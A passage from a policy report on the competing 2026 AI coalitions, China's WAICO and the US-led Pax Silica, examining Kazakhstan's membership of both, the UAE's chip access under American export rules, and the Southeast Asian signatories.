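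The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of the other 37 signatories if China reserved them all for WAICO. Spread across the roughly 130 developing countries, it would be fewer than eight a year each. A couple of dozen trained officials might still be a gain for Lesotho or Togo, where a ministry may have nobody who works on AI full time. The benefit would also depend on what the courses teach, since a course on running a hospital chatbot would not help anyone to test one.

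None of these offers appears to depend on joining WAICO. The centres are for regional blocs whose members include several Pax Silica signatories: Singapore and the Philippines in ASEAN, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in the Arab League, Chile and Panama in CELAC, and India in BRICS. A government can therefore sign the American declaration and still have a share in a Chinese-backed centre, unless Washington objects. This makes the offers generous but gives governments less reason to join WAICO.

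Members may gain more from the matching platform than from the training. Chinese firms would be the obvious suppliers. Xinhua counted more than 6,200 AI companies in China in 2025 and put the core industry's output at over 1.2 trillion yuan, about 175 billion dollars. A member that needs, say, software for reading X-rays in rural clinics could find a seller quickly, and the seller would gain a foreign market where American companies may not be competing very hard.

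### What China can supply

China is best placed to supply models. Sebastian Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher, compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A government that wants to run a strong model on its own machines therefore has good reason to choose a Chinese one.

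A ministry in Lisbon can download Kimi as easily as one in Lusaka, so governments don't need WAICO to get the model. WAICO could help afterwards, for example by adapting a model to local languages, training the people who maintain it and finding computers to run it on.

Computing capacity is the weak point in what China can offer members. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same power. The gap between the two countries' total capacity may be narrower or wider than the gap between these two sites. Either way, any chips that Huawei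 ships to Africa or Southeast Asia are unavailable to Chinese laboratories.

Members have already asked for more than this allows. At the Shanghai conference, the Cambodian prime minister, Hun Manet, called for developing countries to have wider access to advanced models and computing power. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so China could probably equip a few national or regional centres. It does not look able to meet the request for all members for some years.

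Chinese law may also limit what members receive. On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that licensing would be simplified for later open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

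The draft's treatment of restricted models that are not open is awkward for WAICO members, because it covers installing such a model abroad but not using it through a website or an app. A foreign health ministry could use one over the internet without Beijing's permission, sending its patients' data through someone else's servers, but would need permission to run a copy at home. This fits poorly with the emphasis on sovereignty. The permission requirement also means that both coalitions are led by states that can refuse to export what their partners most want.

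### China's case for the organisation

Beijing's argument starts with who is represented in AI governance. In a commentary on the ratification, the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) argued that governance is fragmented and lags behind fast-changing AI, and that developing countries have far too little say in how AI is governed. Xi told the conference that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo performance by one country. Guterres made a similar point there, saying that neither a few states nor a few companies could govern the technology.

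The membership lists support the argument. Thirteen African states had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July, and none of the 25 states on the Pax Silica list is African. Ethiopia and Zambia were hardly choosing between two invitations in 2026. Older forums such as the G7 process are closed to them. They can speak in the UN dialogue, but it has no money of its own for AI, which Guterres hopes to change with a proposed global AI development fund.

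Fragmentation is a less convincing reason for a new body, since WAICO adds another to a crowded field. China answers that WAICO will strengthen the UN's role, and supporting the UN is one of the organisation's three priorities. But Guterres also asked in Shanghai for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability. WAICO could start helping the UN with AI governance by working on those standards, but so far it has not.

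### Chinese standards by default

The main worry about WAICO is that its members will end up with Chinese-led standards without choosing them. SESEC raises this as an open question, noting that most members have limited technical capacity and that the arrangement resembles the Belt and Road. It can happen without a vote or treaty clause. A Chinese university trains the officials, a Chinese company supplies the model, and Chinese engineers set it up using the test procedures they know. When the ministry later needs a national rule, the procedure already in use is the easiest to copy. Standards ordinarily spread through borrowed drafts, but here nearly all the drafts come from China.

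Whether that would be bad for safety depends on which standards members adopt. China's rules for generative AI are fairly strict. A 2024 technical document from its cybersecurity standards committee, later the basis of a national standard, lists 31 kinds of risk. Developers must test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. A country with no testing would gain a working method. But the first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. A government that copied the whole document would therefore import political censorship, which some members might welcome, along with the checks for discrimination and privacy.

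Mutual recognition of assessments would strengthen the effect. If WAICO built the platforms that the 2025 action plan describes, a certificate from one member would be valid in the others. Few members could run their own assessments at first, so China would issue most certificates, many of them for Chinese models. Tran's argument that authority passes to whoever runs the audits would then apply to China more than to any middle power.

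China replies that membership binds nobody. CCTV News reported that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and that members will treat each other as sovereign equals. The action plan would develop standards through existing international bodies in which Western states also take part, such as the International Organization for Standardization. Stanciuc quotes a Chinese position paper, prepared for a UN meeting on digital security in July 2026, which states that countries "have the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology. Open-weight models support this claim, because users can modify and retest them without asking the developer.

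This is a good answer to the charge of coercion, but it doesn't address the possibility of members adopting a Chinese draft by default. A small ministry may have every right to write its own test procedure and still lack the staff to do it. The reply is more persuasive for members with some capacity. Vietnam and Kazakhstan, for example, had passed AI laws before they signed, so a Chinese draft would have to compete with existing rules.

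The stress on sovereignty also limits what WAICO could do for safety, even if its members wanted more. It protects China from being asked to account for its models, just as it protects Kenya from having Chinese rules forced on it. A member that relied on a Chinese system in its hospitals or tax office might reasonably want to see the developer's test results or send its own specialists to Shanghai to repeat the tests, but nothing in the published accounts of the treaty would entitle it to either.

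## Kazakhstan: membership of both coalitions

Kazakhstan backed the Chinese organisation before the American coalition existed. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev supported China's proposal in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *Kazakh president voices support for China's global AI cooperation initiative* (2025). He repeated his support to a council of Kazakh and Chinese businesses soon afterwards, as Usmanova reported in *Kazakhstan backs China's push for global AI cooperation organization* (2025). Accounts that begin in June 2026 can therefore wrongly suggest that Kazakhstan joined the American coalition first and then reconsidered.

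On 25 June 2026 Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister in charge of AI, signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity statement in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, and evidently wanted to be a prominent member. The next day Tokayev spoke second at the Shanghai conference, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general, and opened in Mandarin, according to RUSI. He offered to host WAICO's first meeting and its regional office for Central Asia, according to the presidential office's own account, *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Akorda, 2026).

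### The draft letter

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that signed the AI Opportunity statement (reprinted as ChinaTechNews, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). The draft warned that the United States would exclude from its coalition any country that also joined Beijing's. It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "a commitment" incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and urged governments to "choose deliberately", without naming China. An American official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways".

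The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when Washington planned to send it or whether officials might still change it. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

Some of the 35 governments addressed in the letter never signed the Declaration, so the letter would hold them to a commitment they had not made. Kazakhstan was the only country known to be in both coalitions, which suggests that the letter was also meant to deter others, such as Singapore, from accepting an invitation to WAICO. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the letter as an attempt to make up for the framework's lack of binding force.

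The United States may already have complained in private. Paul Kapur, the American assistant secretary of state for the region, met the Kazakh foreign minister in Astana on 12 August, two days before the Reuters story. The Kazakh government's summary, *Kazakhstan and the United States Discussed Prospects* (2026), covers energy, minerals, technology and water but mentions neither coalition. *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), by Azattyq Asia, Radio Free Europe's Russian-language Central Asian service, cites a local news portal's report that Kapur raised concerns about Kazakhstan's part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. The Azattyq article places the visit in late August, so either Kapur went twice or one of the dates is wrong.

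### What has happened since

The letter was still unsent on 7 September, according to Azattyq Asia, and neither government had commented on it. Washington does not appear to have sent it by early December, although it could have done so without announcing it. Kazakhstan still belonged to both coalitions on 22 October. It did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did any other state that joined Pax Silica after February, so its absence is weak evidence that it was punished.

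Astana has given no direct public answer, but it continues to work with China. On 18 August, four days after the Reuters story, the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for scientific research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). They are also developing specialised models for managing water. Around the start of September, Tokayev told Xinhua that Kazakhstan's views on fair access to technology were in line with China's, and he called WAICO a significant step towards international coordination.

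Kazakhstan also continued to work with American companies. On 2 October the state-backed operator Kazakhtelecom and a local arm of Firebird, an American data-centre developer, signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. By then, Washington had not visibly penalised Kazakhstan for joining WAICO.

Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that joining both coalitions was not a mistake, but that Astana had probably not expected Washington to draw a red line. He thought the pressure could easily backfire. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told Haidar that the pressure would fail, partly because China offers open models while the Americans are moving away from them. That contrast is weaker than it sounds, since Kazakhstan's two flagship Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights that the American company Meta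 published.

Kazakhstan will soon have chances to clarify its position. Tokayev is due at the G20 summit in Miami this month at President Trump's invitation, and Kazakhstan has not yet ratified the WAICO agreement. Delaying ratification would be the easiest concession to make, since Kazakhstan would keep its signature and its good relations with Beijing.

### Why Astana wanted both

Kazakhstan has long hedged under a foreign policy it calls "multi-vector". Kassenova (2026), in *Kazakhstan*, describes the country as a "lightweight" by the usual measures of power, but one that matters because of its location and resources. The policy became more deliberate after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Kukeyeva, in *From Balancing to Active Hedging*, identifies six directions in which Astana now hedges, including Russia, China, Europe and the United States, and argues that Kazakhstan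 turns membership of international forums into economic and political gains. On this view, joining two AI coalitions in three weeks was fairly routine.

Kazakhstan's main offer to the American side is minerals. It produced about 40 per cent of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It also produces copper, titanium and beryllium. Projects to produce some of the minerals that Washington most wants from outside China are still only planned: a gallium plant with a supply agreement with Japan's Mitsubishi, and a tungsten project with American support.

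The government wants to process more of this at home, because oil still makes up about half of exports. "We aim to move beyond the role of a raw materials supplier," Madiyev said when he signed the Declaration. *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment* (Alimzhanov 2026) calls the accession an investment signal, which probably best describes what Kazakhstan hoped to gain in Washington.

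Kazakhstan's strongest reason for staying close to the United States is access to chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200, and the first was delayed while the country waited for an American export licence, according to RUSI. In June 2026 the AI ministry signed framework agreements with Firebird, an Nvidia partner, for a much larger project at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The minister says the site, called Data Center Valley, will hold 100,000 Nvidia processors, with a planned investment of 10 billion dollars. Kazakhstan plans to bring 186 megawatts of capacity into use in 2027. Chinese suppliers cannot offer chips of that quality in those numbers, and the United States can stop the shipments by withholding licences.

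China's importance to Kazakhstan is mainly commercial. Trade between the two countries reached a record 49 billion dollars in 2025, and Chinese companies have invested more than 30 billion in Kazakhstan, according to Akorda's *Kassym-Jomart Tokayev meets with the executives of Chinese high-tech companies* (2026). About 85 per cent of rail freight between China and Europe crosses Kazakhstan. During Tokayev's visit to Shanghai, companies signed more than 70 commercial documents worth over 15 billion dollars in total. Many such documents never lead to projects, but the sum is about sixty times the 250 million dollars the State Department intends for the whole Pax Silica Fund.

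Russia is also a consideration. It has close military, political and economic ties with Kazakhstan, but Kazakhstan has avoided endorsing the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kazakhstan*. In May 2026 the two governments signed terms for Kazakhstan's first nuclear power plant, which will cost $16.4 billion, as *The Week in Kazakhstan* (2026) reported. Four of Kazakhstan's five land neighbours, including Russia, signed the WAICO agreement, so staying out would have been more conspicuous.

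### Do the two sets of commitments conflict?

The American official argues that a country cannot credibly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a body that China designed to promote a competing one. Defenders of double membership answer that neither text requires anything that the other forbids.

| Pax Silica wording | Nearest WAICO commitment | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable suppliers | Narrow the technology gap between countries | None: buying from both sides reduces dependence on either |
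| "Endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology | None on computing access or procurement in Kazakhstan's official summary | None in the wording, but Washington decides whom it trusts |
| Coordinate against dumping and overcapacity | A non-discriminatory environment for AI development | Possible, if Kazakhstan joined measures against Chinese AI products |
| Cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control" | The same non-discrimination commitment | Possible, where Chinese firms work near American chips |
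| Champion "pro-growth" regulation (June statement) | Common approaches to governance, standards and safety | Only if WAICO adopts strict rules |
| Explore joint exports of "our AI stack" (June statement) | Harmonised standards and support for open-source software | Commercial rivalry, but no breach |

The defenders of dual membership are right that the two texts are compatible. Neither contains an exclusivity clause, and The Times of Central Asia notes that Kazakhstan's summary of the WAICO agreement describes cooperation on civilian AI and does not mention data sharing or controlled technology. But this is a limited point, because the texts require so little that they could hardly contradict each other.

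The clause on sensitive technology comes closest to supporting Washington, but published versions of it differ. The copies published by the Government of Lithuania and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs end at "undue access, influence, or control". NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* adds "by countries or entities of concern", which would make it much easier to argue that joining a Chinese-led body breaks the pledge. The longer version was probably an earlier draft, in which case the signatories settled for wording that leaves room for ties with China.

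A real conflict is more likely at Ekibastuz. On 16 July, about a month after the framework agreements with Firebird, Tokayev presented Data Center Valley to Chinese executives, including one from Huawei, and invited them to invest. A Chinese company that supplied the network equipment or ran a neighbouring building might gain access to American hardware or to the data passing through it. This would matter more for the newer Nvidia chips planned for the site than for the H200, which Washington has agreed to let Nvidia sell to China. But the risk comes from who builds and runs the site, and it would be the same if Kazakhstan were not a member of WAICO.

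The United States can already deal with it more precisely through export licences, which can set conditions, project by project, on who may enter a building, maintain the equipment and rent the computing power. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, seemed to favour this approach in January. Asked at the Hudson Institute about countries with close ties to China, including Kazakhstan, he said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity" and distinguished minerals from chip manufacturing. The draft letter drops that distinction. It would put Kazakh uranium and tungsten at risk over a concern about data centres, although reducing dependence on Chinese minerals is one of Pax Silica's main aims.

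Washington's stronger argument is that if WAICO's members end up with Chinese test methods, certificates and equipment by default, a country that has built its public services that way might find it expensive to meet American security requirements. The published commitments don't show that this is happening, but a government can't easily undo such choices once it has made them. This is a reason to watch what Kazakhstan buys and which standards it adopts, but it doesn't yet justify expelling the country.

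### Whether the rules at home have changed

Kazakhstan's AI law predates both memberships. Tokayev signed it in November 2025, a month before Pax Silica began, and it took effect on 18 January 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses, such as covertly manipulating people, and requires providers to tell users about AI-generated material. These provisions resemble the EU's AI Act more than they resemble anything either coalition has produced.

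The other main texts also came too early to result from membership. The Digital Code took effect on 12 July, between the two signatures, but Tokayev had signed it in January. The government adopted its digital strategy, which runs to 2029, in early June. There is no sign yet that either coalition has led Kazakhstan to tighten or loosen a rule, but there has been little time for that to happen.

Officials now talk about regulation differently depending on where they are. In Washington, Madiyev listed "innovation-friendly regulation" among the benefits of signing, a phrase that a minister could later use to justify softening the AI law. In Shanghai, Tokayev called it "extremely important" to create "common standards for testing and certifying" AI systems, and proposed a permanent group of experts on regulation, standards and ethics. Haidar reports that Kazakhstan asked for common approaches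 to security, transparency and accountability at the UN dialogue in Geneva that month. The government's statement on joining Pax Silica does not mention testing models.

A government seeking weak rules would be unlikely to ask for certification standards in Shanghai, where nobody was demanding them. Kazakhstan also has a practical reason to want them, because its law requires someone to decide whether a system is high-risk and whether its safeguards work, which is difficult without an agreed method. Kazakhstan will probably adopt the method of whichever body first offers a usable one, and WAICO is the only one of the two coalitions that Tokayev is known to have asked.

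## The United Arab Emirates: chip access through bilateral terms

The United Arab Emirates had American approval to buy advanced AI chips before Pax Silica existed. It signed the Declaration on 14 January 2026, and six months later Washington gave it easier access to chips than any of its Gulf neighbours has. That access rests on terms that the two governments and a handful of companies had been working out since 2023, rather than on coalition membership. Saudi Arabia, which has joined neither coalition, won approval for the same number of chips on the same day as the Emirates.

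### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls American exports, sorts countries into groups. Group A:5 contains close allies, mostly in Europe and Asia. Group D:5 contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China, while D:1 and D:4 contain other countries of concern to the United States, mainly over military technology and missiles. Whether a buyer needs an export licence depends on the chip, its destination and where the buyer's parent company is based.

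In October 2023 the bureau extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to every country in these three D groups that did not belong to an allied group. These countries included the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kazakhstan, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Officials feared that Chinese companies would obtain chips through the Middle East that they could not buy at home, according to Digital Watch's *US eases AI chip exports to Middle Eastern data centres*. A separate control covered companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country, wherever they operated, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

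In the autumn of 2024 the bureau began letting data centre operators that passed one demanding review receive chips without a new licence for each shipment. The review covered physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*.

The Biden administration's last rule, in January 2025, went much further by requiring a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorting countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, while embargoed countries could buy nothing. The Emirates and most other states, in the middle tier, were each limited to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to 2027, though a government could raise its limit by agreeing security terms with Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

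Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. By June 2026 it had not published a replacement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In the meantime the 2023 requirement still applied to the Gulf, so the end of the tiers did not by itself bring any chips there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule now in force, took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repealed the tiers, eighteen months after Commerce dropped them in practice. It kept the licence requirement for the D groups and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips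 in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sales.

The same rule covers computing power that a company rents. The bureau had held since 2009 that giving a foreign customer remote access to a computer was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent, in a third country, chips that exporters could not ship to it. A licence is now necessary if a data centre anywhere will provide such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Data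 centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

### How G42 became an acceptable customer

The main Emirati buyer is G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. Until 2023 G42 used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese technology companies, and American officials worried that technology sold to it would end up in China. Late that year its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not keep both its American and Chinese partners. By February 2024 its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

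Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42 that April, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. As part of the deal, the companies negotiated an assurance agreement with the American and Emirati governments. Both companies promised to follow American and international rules on trade, security, "responsible AI" and business integrity, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. In effect, Microsoft vouched for G42, which helped the American government because it could not easily inspect the company itself.

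Microsoft says it also obtained licences from the Biden administration for the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, for its data centres in the Emirates. The Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September 2025. American companies operating in the country were thus ahead of Emirati ones in obtaining chips.

Some in Washington remained cautious after the break with China. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) mentions G42's reported ties to Huawei as one possible reason for the State Department's caution, and says members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the Emirates' wider relationship with China.

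### From the campus agreement to the first chips

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. It centred on a campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, the largest such site outside the United States. G42 is building the campus's first large section, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

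The agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* (2026). Deliveries fell far short of that. The US Commerce Department approved the first sales under the agreement in the autumn. The UAE had first promised to invest a similar sum in the United States, according to investingLive's *US approves Nvidia AI chip sales to UAE* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. G42 was not among the buyers, according to Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* (2025).

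On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the Emirati company G42 and the same number for Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. Just Security estimates that each allocation would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. G42's allocation was about a third of what it had reportedly expected for a single year. Commerce attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The first batch of chips under the May 2025 agreement reached the Emirates in May 2026, according to the country's ambassador in Washington.

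### What changed in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 Commerce moved the Emirates out of the D groups and into A:5, alongside America's established allies. The text, which the Federal Register published as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), is narrower than the headline. Most companies in the country still need a licence for advanced chips. The exceptions are:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
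- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The final recipient and every end user of a shipment must be on this list. Other companies can ask to join it, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, is not on the list but can expect a favourable review of its licence applications.

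The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them, the companies must become American by then or apply again. Just Security reports an Emirati promise that American investors would own most of G42, which would give Washington more legal power over it.

Just Security mainly objects that the July rule gave up the conditions attached to licences. Commerce had used the 2025 licences to limit remote use by Chinese customers, and those limits lapsed once no licence was required. The November rule seems to restore part of this protection. Commerce stated in July that being on the approved list does not override its controls on particular end uses, which include the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. G42 would therefore need a licence to rent them more than the threshold amount. Below the threshold, it has more freedom than it had under the 2025 licences.

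### Did joining Pax Silica bring the chips?

Joining Pax Silica does not explain the early approvals, which all came before the Emirates joined. The G42 licence came three weeks before the coalition's launch. The July easing is harder to judge because it came six months after accession and two weeks after the second Pax Silica summit, where G42, Core42 and MGX were part of the Emirati delegation.

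The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the easing by citing the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, which dates from September 2024, and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule also cites Emirati investment in the United States and the country's own export controls, and refers to the May 2025 framework, but it does not mention Pax Silica. Just Security raises the possibility that financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner, Sheikh Tahnoon, played a role. Tahnoon had bought a stake worth half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump and Witkoff families founded. The timing is suggestive, but neither it nor the timing of the coalition membership proves what led to the easing.

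Other members' experience is also evidence against the idea that joining Pax Silica eases access to chips. Qatar joined two days before the Emirates and is in one of the groups that still need licences. Singapore, one of the seven original signatories, also signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. That same day the United States announced the rule that requires a licence for most chip exports to Singapore, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

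Membership could still have helped a little. In February 2026 G42 proposed a system that would show continuously where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. It designed the system for Pax Silica and offered it as a model for other members, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reported. The offer may have reassured officials deciding on chip deliveries. G42 would have had to provide such assurances anyway, but the coalition seems to have given it an audience for them.

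Pax Silica membership looks like a way for the Emirati government to consolidate a position it had already won. Saeed Al Hajeri, the minister who led the delegation in June, called Pax Silica "a practical framework" for an existing partnership, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). A state that helps write the coalition's rules on trusted chips is less likely to be disadvantaged by them.

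### Saudi Arabia, which has joined neither

As far as the published lists show, Saudi Arabia had still not joined either coalition in early December 2026. Only WAICO's 38th signatory is unnamed, and a Saudi signature would very likely have been reported. Saudi Arabia also does not appear to have signed the AI Opportunity statement, although neighbouring Bahrain did so without joining Pax Silica.

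Saudi Arabia stayed out but still received the November 2025 approval. Humain received at least some of its chips that December, about five months before the Emirates reported its first batch. The kingdom had by then reached its own understanding with Washington. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, said the G42 and Humain deals both rest on agreements between governments (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

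Saudi Arabia has not received the July upgrade and still needs licences. The known approval covers about 6 per cent of the 600,000 Nvidia chips that Humain has spoken of buying over three years. In October 2026 Humain announced a further programme with Nvidia of around 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting this quarter, with larger deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer is due to get 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). It is not clear whether the 2025 approval covers these chips or Humain needs a new one.

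The defence relationship explains the gap between the two countries better than Pax Silica membership does. Commerce gives that relationship as its reason, and Qatar, a member, has had no such upgrade either. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and others to ask for the same treatment. If Riyadh obtains it without signing the Declaration, the case for a membership effect will be even weaker.

Both countries also depend on politics in Washington, where lawmakers have pressed for several chip-control bills in the annual defence act. Hancock reports that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to pay more attention to compliance and to checks on how customers use the chips.

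### Security conditions are not safety conditions

A security condition limits who may receive, enter, use or resell something. A safety condition concerns what an AI system can do or how it behaves, such as a requirement to evaluate a model before release or to report a serious failure. The two are easy to confuse because officials often use the words together. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the January 2025 rule as offering chips to those who accepted "safety and security mitigations", but the duties for approved data centres, as described in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), were security conditions.

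| Arrangement | What the conditions cover | Model evaluation or incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, April 2024 | Chinese equipment, trade and security rules | Only a general promise to follow "responsible AI" rules |
| Data-centre route, autumn 2024 | Physical security and cybersecurity | None |
| Country tiers, January 2025 | Chip numbers, data-centre security, theft of model weights | None |
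| G42 and Humain licences, November 2025 | Security, and reporting to Commerce | None announced |
| G42's proposed system, February 2026 | Location, control and authorised use of chips | None |
| Emirati rule, July 2026 | Approved recipients and end users | None |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Customers' ownership, renting to Chinese companies | None |

The Microsoft agreement comes closest to requiring safety tests, but its promise to obey the rules on responsible AI adds little because neither the United States nor the Emirates had a general law requiring such tests in 2024. The terms of the November 2025 licences are the least certain, since the Commerce Department does not publish licences. Its phrase "reporting requirements" probably means reports on where the chips are and who uses them, because chip diversion was the concern throughout.

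The lack of a testing requirement is odd in the November 2026 rule, because Commerce justifies the rule partly by dangers that model evaluations try to measure, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. The rule keeps large amounts of computing power away from companies from certain countries. An approved customer could still train a model with the same dangerous abilities, and nothing in the chip rules would require anyone to test it. The repeal of the tiers also removed the export control on model weights, which had at least addressed the theft of such a model.

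G42 made its safety commitments outside the bilateral chip deals. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it was one of 16 companies that promised a framework for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. It published its framework in February 2025, setting thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities and promising stronger safeguards for models that reach them. This is slight evidence that safety practices spread through the older forums, in this case to a company that was then seeking American chips. The commitment is voluntary, and no published chip approval depends on it.

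The US government could have tied G42's chip access to model testing. An export licence can carry almost any condition, and the Commerce Department, which grants the licences, also runs the government's centre for testing AI models. It might have asked G42 to let the centre evaluate any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such a condition seems unlikely to have driven customers to other suppliers, since China cannot yet offer comparable chips in these quantities and G42 accepted much more intrusive demands about its equipment and shareholders. The stronger objection is that the federal government does not require such testing of American developers at home. If G42 does not become an American company by 6 April 2027, it will have to apply again, and Commerce could then set new conditions.

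## Southeast Asia: one regional guide, two coalitions

The eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have split over the two coalitions. Singapore and the Philippines signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar and Brunei signed the WAICO agreement. Thailand and Timor-Leste appear on neither list. ASEAN governments endorsed a common guide to AI governance in February 2024, nearly two years before either coalition existed, so the region is a good place to check whether joining rival coalitions makes national rules diverge.

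### Who signed, and who confirms it

Five of the seven WAICO members signed at the ceremony on 16 July 2026. The telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, signed for Cambodia (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance*, 2026), and the deputy prime minister signed for Laos (Vientiane Times, *Laos becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body*). Indonesia's state news agency, ANTARA, lists Malaysia and Myanmar among the other founders (*Indonesia joins WAICO as founding member to boost AI development*).

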